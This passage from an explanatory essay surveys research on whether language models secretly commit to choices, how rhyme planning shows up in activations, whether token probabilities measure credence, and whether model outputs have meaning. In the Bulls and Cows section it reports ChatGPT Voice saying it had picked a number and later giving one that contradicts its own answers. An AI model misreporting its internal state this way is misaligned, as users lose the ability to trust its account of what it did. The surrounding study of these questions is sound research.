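| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

The last column is for a system with a private working memory, a short set of notes that the user cannot see. After each reply, a separate step rewrote the notes, and the model received them at the next turn. The notes were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth of the length needed to keep all the reasoning. Larger models without such notes did only slightly better than smaller ones, so size doesn't seem to make up for not having the word written down.

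Keeping notes is not always enough, however. In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness and answered questions about symptoms. The same kind of notes raised GPT-OSS 120B's score from 26 to 96 per cent, but Qwen3 32B's only from 12 to 18 per cent.

Baldelli and colleagues also played Hangman with Gemini 3, whose interface showed a summary of its reasoning. In its first turn, the model settled on "GALAXY" and displayed six blanks. When the user asked whether there was an A, the new reasoning gave the word as "JUNGLE", and the model replied that there was no A. So the model did choose a word at the start, but by the next turn it could no longer read the reasoning that contained it.

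### What contradictions and consistent games can show

A user usually cannot branch a conversation, but can check whether a host's answers are consistent. Kocakir and Ugurdag ran this check with the game Bulls and Cows, in which the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. There are 27,216 possible numbers, so a program can list every number that still fits the host's answers.

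In November 2026 they played five games with ChatGPT Voice, the spoken version of ChatGPT. A program chose each guess from the numbers that fitted ChatGPT's answers so far. ChatGPT said at the start of every game that it had picked a number, but in every game its answers became contradictory between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, the first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. The program guessed it, and ChatGPT replied that just two digits were correct and in the right place. When asked for its number at the end of each game, ChatGPT gave one in four games, and each contradicted at least four of its answers. In the other game, it said that it had forgotten the number.

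These contradictions make it likely that there was no number, but they don't prove it, because a host that had a number and scored the guesses badly would also contradict itself. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. It finished without a contradiction in only 13.5 per cent of games. When the researchers told it the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings of size, weight and so on, that figure rose to only 27.5 per cent, so most of the failures can't be due to a missing object. It is also not public whether ChatGPT Voice keeps hidden reasoning between turns.

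A game without contradictions is even weaker evidence of whether the host had a number. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host with no fixed number. At each turn it randomly picks a number consistent with its earlier answers, scores the guess against that number, and then forgets it. This host never contradicts itself, and players need an average of 5.92 guesses to beat it, the same as against an honest host. Whether a host had a number is a plain fact, but its answers alone are not enough to establish it.

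Whoever runs the system can make that fact checkable. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a program outside the model should pick the number and score the guesses. Before the first guess, the program would publish a code calculated from the number and some random digits. The code doesn't reveal the number, but the player can use it at the end to check that nobody has changed the number.

### What identical states leave open

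The twenty-questions argument rules out a choice that was made in one run and left no trace in the text, but not a preference that all runs share. If the model gives "teapot" a probability of 0.98 just before the reveal, nearly every regenerated reply will say "teapot", even though no run chose it beforehand. Regenerating the reply can therefore provide evidence against a secret choice, if the answers differ, but not evidence for one.

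Models do have such preferences. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secret word, GPT-OSS 120B's most frequent answer was "planet" and GPT-OSS 20B's was "python". In the number game, the version of GPT-4o that scored close to 1 answered yes to 7 in 60.5 per cent of trials at temperature 1, and in 89.5 per cent at temperature 0.1. This model seems to have strongly preferred 7 before anyone asked, but its preference was the same in every conversation.

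At temperature zero, with consistent arithmetic, the text fixes the answer, so in one sense the answer is settled before the model gives it. That doesn't mean the answer is already stored somewhere, just as the product of two large numbers is settled before anyone multiplies them but need not be stored anywhere. Shkolnikov points out that the final question adds tokens and so changes the model's state. The network may first work out the answer after reading the question, even if that answer never varies.

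The question "Had it decided?" is therefore ambiguous. It may be about whether this run contained a choice that another run could have made differently, whether the model's state already made one answer nearly certain, or whether some part of the network already represented the answer and then caused the model to give it. Only examining the network's activations can settle the third question, which researchers have mostly studied using rhyming poetry.

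### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported evidence that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it picks the ending of the second line first and writes towards it, rather than choosing words one by one and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

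The researchers used a second network to break the activations down into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, describes how the researchers then suppressed both features and activated one for "green", trying one position in the text at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, activating the feature for a new word made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. The model also changed the words before the ending to lead up to it.

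This is good evidence against pure improvisation, but it doesn't conflict with the twenty-questions argument. The network calculated the features at the line break from the text before it, so they are the same in every run that begins with the carrot line. Two candidates were active, and the text written afterwards could still favour either. The model had narrowed down its ending in advance, but it hadn't made a hidden choice that might have differed in another run. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan.

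### Does the plan affect the words before it?

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular word or concept later, and the same representation must cause it to write earlier words that prepare for it. Detecting a future word in the activations is not enough to show planning. The paper gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, whose future tokens are easy to predict even though it needs no plan to produce them.

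Their simplest test requires a model to plan only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because the next word is "accountant". Qwen3 14B, the largest model whose features they examined, correctly chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of such cases, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Suppressing such features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold corrected many of the cases where a model had wrongly written "a".

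The features for the planned word, "accountant", seem to raise the score of "an" mostly through further steps that select the article, rather than directly. When Hanna and Ameisen froze the other features so that the planned word could not act through them, its effect became much weaker.

The same models did much less planning in couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to the new rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of cases. The rest of the second line often changed too, but the new wording did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the old wording had. In most cases, the models seemed to write the line with little planning and pick up the rhyme sound from earlier text as the end approached.

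Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar gap between having information and using it. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations, to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. The probes did well on the largest model in each of three families. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Up to 63 per cent of the new lines took the other rhyme in Gemma 3 27B, but hardly any did in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in those two models, so they seem to take the rhyme directly from that word and make little use of the information at the line break.

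Jacopin repeated the Anthropic experiment on four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the line break. When he activated a new word there, one model usually began the next line with that word and left the rhyme unchanged. He also replaced everything the network had computed at the line break with what it had computed for a poem with a different rhyme. The ending changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he replaced nothing. Jacopin does not consider this a refutation of Anthropic's result, since the models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and he used a different method to find features.

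*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in both rhyming and question answering. Part of the disagreement is about where the relevant information is stored. According to Ma and Rui, that study found it at the last word of the first line in most of the open models tested, as did their own experiments. The rest is about what counts as a plan, since a model that stores the sound it has to match has narrowed down its ending without yet choosing the word "rabbit".

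So we can find out whether a model had decided, and the answer differs from case to case. The models in Shkolnikov's study had not chosen an option when told to do so secretly, whereas Gemini 3 had chosen "GALAXY" and then lost it. Qwen3 14B often had "accountant" ready before it wrote "an", and Claude 3.5 Haiku had at least two possible endings ready before it began its line about the rabbit. None of these findings depended on the model's own report that it had made a choice.

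## Do a model's probabilities measure what it believes?

Philosophers call a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1, a credence. Credences attach to propositions, whereas a language model's probabilities attach to tokens. Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*, and the model gives the token "Yes" a probability of 0.9. This doesn't by itself show that the model is 90 per cent sure that Fincher directed it, because "Yes" expresses different propositions in answer to different questions, and people can express the proposition about Fincher in many other words.

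Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask what researchers mean when they report a model's confidence, and whether their methods can measure it. They argue that most such reports are literal claims about degrees of belief. The reports can't be shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence in facts about the world as well as in which token comes next. Many researchers also want more than a useful number that matches how often the model is right. They say they want models to be honest about their confidence, and some warn that a model could produce the right numbers by imitating a well-informed person, which is a concern only if the model has its own confidence to misreport.

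This argument is about what researchers mean, and they could still be wrong. Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that models have credences. Even if models have them, Keeling and Street doubt all three of the usual ways to measure them.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it, but the reply is sampled at random, so the figure depends partly on chance. Researchers can instead ask the original question 100 times and count the answers. If 95 of them name Fincher, they infer a credence of about 0.95. But the count depends on the temperature, which the user can change without changing anything the model has learned. Keeling and Street suggest using temperature 1 without excluding any tokens, because this reproduces the distribution the model learned in training. They add that nobody has explained why the frequencies should reflect credences even at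 these settings.

### From token probabilities to a credence

The third way is to read the token probabilities directly, which requires a rule for turning them into a credence. Suppose the question is "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and the model gives these probabilities for the first token of its reply:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "yes" | 0.20 |
| "Yeah" | 0.05 |
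| "No" | 0.15 |
| Anything else | 0.10 |

Keeling and Street's Simple Bridge Principle equates the model's credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.50. This ignores "yes" and "Yeah", which give the same answer. The Additive Bridge Principle sums the probabilities of "Yes" and all its equivalents, which gives 0.75. But some of the remaining probability may belong to tokens such as "triangle", which mean neither yes nor no and seem irrelevant to what the model believes. The Normalised Bridge Principle therefore divides the total for yes by the combined total for yes and no, which gives 0.75/0.90, or 0.83.

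Keeling and Street reject all three principles. They object to the last one because the remaining tokens may include "Probably" or "Unlikely", which do express an attitude to the proposition. The credence would be 0.85 if the whole 0.10 belonged to "Probably" and we counted it as a yes, and 0.75 if it belonged to "Unlikely" and we counted it as a no.

The differences can be much larger. On a harder question, a model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.15, "No" 0.05 and "Probably" 0.80. The Additive Principle then gives 0.15, the Normalised Principle gives 0.75, and counting "Probably" as a yes gives 0.95. None of these figures accounts for the degree of confidence that "probably" itself expresses. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine that degree with the probability of the word. An average would treat a model that says "yes" half the time and "no" half the time like one that always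 says the chances are even, but those seem to be different states of mind, if they are states of mind at all.

Asking the same question in different words, such as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", may also produce different probabilities, and no principle determines which wording to use. Changing the temperature to 0.5 would give a normalised figure of 0.93 instead of 0.83 from the same scores behind the table. All these figures are exact facts about the model and its settings, but there is no reason to call any one of them the model's credence.

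### Credence as a ratio of assent to dissent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a definition very close to the Normalised Principle. They ask the model "Is it the case that $p$?", add up the probabilities of all the ways it might assent, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", and do the same for dissent. The credence is then

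$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

where $as(p)$ is the total for assent and $ds(p)$ the total for dissent. For the Fincher question, this is again 0.83, if none of the other replies count as assent or dissent.

Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged replies on purpose. A speaker should say "I'm certain" only if their credence is high. If a model's hedges helped to determine its credence, researchers could no longer use the credence to check whether the hedges were appropriate. This is a reasonable answer to Keeling and Street, but in the example where "Probably" has a probability of 0.80, it leaves the credence depending on only a fifth of the distribution. They also limit their definition to "revealed belief", what a model reveals by answering questions. This definition would give the wrong result for a model that lies.

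They then ask whether a model's credences ought to be coherent, which requires, for example, that its credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Their answer depends on how developers trained the model. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. If a model has only learned to predict text, its internal states are supposed to help it match that text, which contains many contradictions, so incoherent credences are no fault. But if developers have also trained the model to be truthful, its internal states may acquire truth as an aim, and then the norms of coherence apply.

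Incoherent credences are further from the truth than they need to be. Suppose a model's credence that Fincher directed the film is 0.83 and its credence that he did not is 0.37, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by squaring the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one) and adding the squares. The model scores 0.166 if Fincher directed the film and 1.086 if he did not. Credences of 0.73 and 0.27 would score 0.146 and 1.066, which are lower, and so more accurate, in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that, for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are more accurate whatever the facts are.

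Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so training on ratings may not give a model quite the right aim. They also note that incoherence in an actual model is hard to interpret, because it could be a failure of rationality or a successful imitation of contradictory text. Incoherence does seem to occur. Freedman and Toni cite their earlier finding that the credences models report do not satisfy basic axioms of probability.

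### Predicting text and giving the right answer

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, give a different reason not to treat token probabilities as credences. They distinguish distribution estimation, or matching how often each continuation occurs in text, from response prediction, or giving the best answer. The best guess for the bent coin is always "heads", although some tosses land tails.

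Wagner and Abend argue that researchers often confuse the two tasks and so misread their results. One of their examples is an experiment by Hu and Levy, who compared two ways of testing a model's grammar. The first gave the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and measured the probability of "are" coming next. The second quoted those words and asked the model which word was most likely to come next. If writers use "are" 80 per cent of the time here, a perfect model should give it a probability of 0.80 in the first test. In the second, "are" is the correct answer, so its probability should be close to 1. According to Wagner and Abend, Hu and Levy assumed that a perfect model would give the same probabilities in both tests, but a gap between the two is not evidence of a deficiency.

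The same reasoning applies to credences. If a model's credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* is 0.83 and its task is to answer correctly, it should say yes every time. It would then give "Yes" a probability of 1, as it would if its credence were 0.6. Wagner and Abend therefore object to studies that treat the probability of an answer as the model's confidence and then criticise the model for wording its answers more cautiously or more boldly than that probability suggests.

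They allow that text probabilities can match the probabilities of events if writers saw what happened and report it faithfully, but writers often don't. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention the colour of a yellow one. But someone who writes a quiz book normally knows the answers. A model that is unsure of the book's next answer will predict it best by giving each candidate a probability equal to its chance of being correct. So token probabilities may be a good guide to a model's uncertainty about facts after the first round of training, and a worse one after developers have rewarded the model for giving the best answer.

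### Calibration

Researchers have tested this by measuring calibration. A model is calibrated if it is right in 70 per cent of the cases where its confidence is 70 per cent, and likewise at every other level. But a model that gets 60 per cent of questions right and always has 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers therefore also use AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

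*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to compare models before and after further training. Many of the models trained to follow instructions put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. This is roughly what Wagner and Abend would expect of a system that always picks its best answer. Mistral's models were an exception, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which consider several options in their written reasoning, largely kept or improved their calibration.

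### Grouping answers by meaning

Most questions are open-ended, so a model can word the same answer in different ways. It might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of how sure the model is of the city. Kuhn and colleagues proposed a solution, semantic entropy, in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it into a widely cited test for unreliable answers in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

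The method samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates how spread out the groups are:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

In the simplest version, $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Suppose we ask a model ten times who directed *Fight Club* and get "David Fincher" four times, "It was Fincher" three times, "Fincher directed it" twice and "Quentin Tarantino" once. If we treat each wording as a separate answer, the entropy is 1.28, which suggests a lot of uncertainty. If we group the answers by meaning, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is only 0.33.

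Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true. The method still depends on judgements about what counts as the same answer. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one reply and "1 October 1998" in others, the program put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Farquhar and colleagues also stress that the method detects only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and can't detect a misconception that the model repeats every time.

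Semantic entropy does less well in newer comparisons. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for it on its own benchmark, against 0.825 for a system that combines it with 30 other features. These figures come from the rival system's developers, but they do show that the 2024 result doesn't hold for every set of questions. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) notes that a small sample can miss plausible answers, and that sorting answers into strict groups ignores partial similarity. It finds that token probabilities and semantic measures tend to fail in different cases, so combining them helps, but that errors a model makes consistently and confidently remain hard to detect.

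### Why agreement between samples can track accuracy

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of why grouping by meaning works when it does. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments, models trained only to predict text, including small ones, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly.

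Nobody had trained the models to be calibrated in this sense. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this calibration follows from learning to predict text. Suppose a model were right only 60 per cent of the time when 70 per cent of its answers agreed. It could then predict the training text better by lowering the probability of every wording of its most common answer in those cases. Training should make such an easy improvement, provided the network can predict which answer it is likely to give before it starts writing, even if it can't identify the correct one.

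The theory predicts two exceptions, and the experiments found both. Training on preferences or rewards has a different objective, so it need not preserve calibration. A Mistral model stayed fairly well calibrated after training on example responses, but became much less so after training on preferences. Written reasoning also disrupts calibration, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. On school mathematics problems, models without further training became underconfident when they reasoned first. Their most common answer was almost always right, even when it was only slightly more common than the others.

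Müller and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about the models that people use. They collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions, with ten samples for each prompt. Agreement between samples was well calibrated even after instruction training and long reasoning, but stated confidence and two methods based on token probabilities were not. Their results may differ from those of Nakkiran and colleagues partly because the two studies measured success differently. Müller and colleagues mainly report the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even if the confidence is consistently too low.

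Developers can also train for calibration directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model when agreement among its answers is a good sign that they are correct. This is useful, but it makes good calibration weaker evidence of an underlying belief, because the training would produce it whether or not the model believed anything.

All these tests compare a number with the truth, but people can have credences that are far from the truth, as overconfident people do. So calibration, whether good or poor, doesn't prove whether a number measures what a model believes. A better test is whether the number predicts what else the model will say and do.

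### Stated confidence

By that test, stated confidence does surprisingly well in the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from a model's responses to 16 prompts, using cases about kidney disease, social science experiments and the game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. For the most capable models, one stated probability provided over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other responses. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher degree of belief to take an action when the prompt described it as a bet than when it described the same choice in terms of how bad mistakes would be.

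Stated confidence has been a worse guide to whether an answer is right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time. Müller and colleagues found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in instruction-trained models, and a slight improvement in some reasoning models. Hedges in ordinary words may be more informative than percentages. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites research in which hedges were often better calibrated than other measures that need only one reply. If so, defining credence without hedges leaves out useful evidence.

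### When the measures disagree

For a one-token answer at temperature 1, the answer's frequency across samples approaches its token probability as the sample grows. This agreement is guaranteed, so it isn't independent evidence of a degree of belief. The model's stated confidence can differ from both. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the probabilities of an answer's tokens explained only 4.9 per cent of the variation in the model's stated confidence. Noise alone doesn't explain this, since confidence ratings of the same answer in separate runs had a correlation of 0.63.

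Researchers should check that they took all their measurements in the same context before treating a disagreement between them as a finding about the model. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each question and answer fixed and changed only the text before the answer. The answer's tokens had an average probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had produced the answer and also asked for a confidence rating. The ranking of the answers by probability changed too. The AUROC of the token probabilities rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of the stated confidence stayed at 0.702, so which measure looked better depended on the prompt. This reversal was clear in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

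Written reasoning can make token probabilities differ from frequencies in a similar way. Suppose that six of ten runs reason their way to Fincher and four to Tarantino, and that by the end of its reasoning each run gives its answer a probability of 0.99. The frequency of "Fincher" is 0.6, but no run ends with a probability near 0.6. Both figures are correct, because they describe the model before and after it reasons. Smolin and Wilder found evidence of this when they let two models reason about a case several times and asked for several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. If these models have credences, each credence may belong to a model together with a particular text, so credences may differ between conversations.

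Other disagreements have simpler explanations. If all 20 of a model's samples name Fincher, each with a stated confidence of 70 per cent, the model may just be giving its best answer every time, as Wagner and Abend recommend. But if the samples name five different directors equally often, each with a stated confidence of 95 per cent, that figure is too high. The film had one director, so even a user who doesn't know who it was can work out that at most a fifth of the answers are right.

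An answer can be wrong even when all three measures agree. If a model has learned a common misconception, the tokens may be probable, the samples may all match and the stated confidence may be high. The measures would then not reveal the error, but they might still accurately reflect what the model believes.

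## Do the sentences a language model produces mean anything?

Comparing a model's confidence with the truth assumes that its answers can be true. If "Fincher directed it" means nothing when a model produces it, the reply is neither right nor wrong, and a calibration score describes only how readers interpret the output. Some philosophers accept this consequence.

Their claim is about the sentences as well as the model. Someone who says "Fincher directed it" usually wants to tell a listener who made the film, and a model may have no such aim. But a photocopier has no such aim either, and a photocopied page is as meaningful as the original. So a model's sentences could have their ordinary English meanings even if the model means nothing by them.

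In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language (strings of characters) has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between a string and a communicative intention, which is the particular content a speaker intends to convey to an audience. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus knows no English but is very good at statistics, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It handles small talk well, but when the islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help.

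A current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears, so the octopus is a poor guide to what a model can write after training on trillions of words. But the argument about meaning doesn't depend on that prediction. If meaning is a relation between strings and intentions, and the training text contains only strings, good advice doesn't show that the system has found the intentions. This conclusion depends heavily on the definition, which a critic can reject. The argument also concerns systems trained only to predict strings, whereas developers train chatbots further on human ratings, and often on images.

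### The argument from intentions

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, by the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, contains a more detailed argument. It does not depend on whether a speaker has ever encountered the things the words stand for.

1. A sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable communicative intentions and related beliefs.
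2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. Therefore the sentences they produce have no literal meaning.

The argument for the first premise begins with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she is talking about the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention helped determine what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

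Pronouns raise the same issue, as in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers first assume that Maya was wearing the glasses, but switch to Sita if they learn that she can see distant things only with her red glasses on. Maya might even have been wearing Sita's glasses. Since the words are the same each time, Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that only the speaker's intention can select one reading. On their view, if a system without intentions writes these sentences, it is indeterminate who wore whose glasses, and the system has asserted nothing. The same goes for "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who measures 130 centimetres. It is true if he is being compared with other five-year-olds and false if he is being compared with people in general.

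Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves, even when a sentence seems to have only one reading, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and that the same string could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions attach meanings to words, but a speaker has to be following a particular set of conventions. In their example, Sita says "There is something in the boot." In Canadian English a boot is footwear, and in British English it can also be the storage space of a car, so what she said depends on which English she intends to speak. Intention isn't enough on its own, because in Toronto she can't use "boot" for part of a car if she has no reason to think that her listeners will understand.

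Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to rely more on this general argument than on the ambiguous cases. Even if nothing selects between the two readings of "bat", the sentence about the window is still very different from gibberish, because it would be false on both readings if the window were empty. To show that such a sentence has no meaning at all, they need the claim that only an intention can connect a string to English. The "boot" case supports this claim less firmly, because where the words came from might also determine which conventions apply to them.

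### Could a model have the right intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think meaningful speech requires only implicit attitudes, not conscious planning, since small children speak meaningfully without any concept of a convention. A system has an implicit belief if it contains internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with them. It has an implicit intention if such a unit explains what it does. When Sita's concept of the flying animal leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends to refer to the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that a language model has nothing like these attitudes.

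Language models process text that has been divided into tokens. A common method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that occur often, so a vocabulary built from English is likely to include "ee" and "ea" but not "aa". Tokens often fail to match words or meaningful parts of words, so the model's input doesn't mark which units have meanings. Speech doesn't mark them either. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound the same, and that listeners have to infer where the words begin and end. A model may likewise recover the meaningful units that its input leaves unmarked.

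Hattiangadi and Schoubye also observe that the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can process proteins or brain scans just as well as text. Because it operates on vectors, they conclude that it cannot distinguish vectors that encode sentences from vectors that encode the brain activity of a fish. This is true of the design but less convincing about a trained network, whose parameters fit one kind of data and would be nearly useless for another. Their argument that a system trained to predict tokens could at most intend to predict tokens has the same weakness as the claim that predicting the next word is all a model does.

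Their most specific claim is that "bat" receives the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment, so the vector can't settle what the output is about. This holds only for the vector with which the network starts. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, describes how attention replaces it with a weighted sum of the vectors for the surrounding words. Suppose, in a much simplified case, that vectors have two entries, one for animals and one for sport. "Bat" starts as (1, 1), "cave" is (2, 0) and "cricket" is (0, 2). If the network gives equal weight to "bat" and to one neighbouring word, the new vector for "bat" is

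$$0.5 \times (1, 1) + 0.5 \times (2, 0) = (1.5,\ 0.5)$$

next to "cave", and (0.5, 1.5) next to "cricket". Real networks transform the vectors before adding them, and repeat the operation in many layers.

Older systems gave "bank" one fixed vector for both rivers and money. In a transformer, training separates the senses because this improves prediction. Stone and Stojnić describe how the vector for "racket" moves in one direction when words such as "tennis" and "serve" are nearby in the text, and in another when the nearby words are "din" and "banging". They cite studies which found that language models encode fine-grained word senses. So the claim that each word has one vector is wrong about the later layers, which produce the output.

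Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that if the context is only "A bat is stuck in the window", the network's vector for "bat" may remain a mixture of meanings, whereas Sita would have had one in mind. They also hold that any set of vectors allows many interpretations, so having two vectors for "bat" doesn't make either of them about animals. But they defined implicit beliefs in terms of systematic correspondence, which researchers can look for. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, cites experiments in which the relations among a model's word vectors resemble the relations among images, or among measurements of brain activity. Whether a model has implicit beliefs in this sense is therefore partly an empirical question, which facts about tokenisation and training alone don't answer.

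### Does random sampling remove the meaning?

Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons is that models choose tokens randomly. Suppose someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. She recalls that the F train stops near the university and says to take it from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street. She could word this in many ways, all expressing the same proposition. A model instead chooses among tokens, some of which mean nothing by themselves, and each choice affects later ones. At any temperature above zero, it can therefore give incompatible answers to the same question, with nothing in the context to explain the difference.

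The comparison is uneven because it sets Sita's sentences against the model's tokens. Her syllables don't express propositions either. A fairer comparison is between the complete replies each might give, and researchers already do something close to this when they group sampled answers by meaning. In the earlier example, nine of ten replies named Fincher, in three different wordings. Those nine are related in the same way as Sita's alternatives, but answers spread over five directors are not. So the contrast Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw is a matter of degree and varies from question to question.

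Suppose a model recommends the F train in 90 per cent of its replies and the 7 train, which doesn't go to West 4th Street, in the other 10 per cent. Two replies can contradict each other only if both mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can avoid this difficulty because they describe false outputs as false "on their most natural interpretation", and they can describe inconsistent outputs the same way. But then the inconsistency is between interpretations that readers supply, and it gives no reason to think the sentences lack meanings of their own.

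A faulty station display that picked its announcements at random would also produce contradictions. "The next train goes to Brighton" would often be false, and passengers would complain for that reason. The announcement keeps the meaning it had when someone wrote it, however the display selects it. With greedy decoding (temperature zero) and consistent arithmetic, the model would recommend the F train every time. If variation deprived a sentence of meaning, switching to greedy decoding would give meaning to the same sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't say this, because they think models lack the necessary intentions at any temperature, so the appeal to randomness adds nothing to their case that the sentence is meaningless.

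This evidence counts more strongly against an intention behind the sentence. Someone who intends to convey that the F train goes to West 4th Street doesn't name another train a moment later for no reason. If the draw alone decides between the two, nothing in the system had determined the answer beforehand, just as no object had been chosen in the game of twenty questions. Stone and Stojnić add that philosophers usually treat an intention as a commitment that restricts what an agent goes on to consider, and that training a system to produce highly rated text needn't give it such commitments. The strength of the evidence depends on how often each answer appears. An even split between two trains suggests that there was no intention to recommend either one, but one stray answer in a thousand suggests very little, since people also misspeak.

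### Can words bring their meaning with them?

Semantic externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. In 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this view to language models, and *Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag 2025) examines their argument in detail. Suppose Luke reads a one-sentence article that credits Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, and he repeats the claim to someone. The claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result, but it is still about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, even though Luke knows nothing else about him. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because it goes back, through the article and earlier writers, to Peano himself.

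The names in a model's training text have histories of this kind too. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that these histories may be enough for a model's words to refer. If so, Bender and Koller were wrong to treat the training text as mere form, since people have used its words to talk about particular things.

The philosopher Saul Kripke, whose work inspired the argument, thought that people who pick up a name must also intend to use it with the same reference as those they got it from. In his example, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The name has reached this person through the usual chain of speakers, but it no longer refers to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that such an intention would have to be very slight, because most speakers couldn't report having it. They see no clear argument either way about whether models can have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye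 object that a general intention to go along with the community could not determine whether "bat" refers to an animal or a cricket bat.

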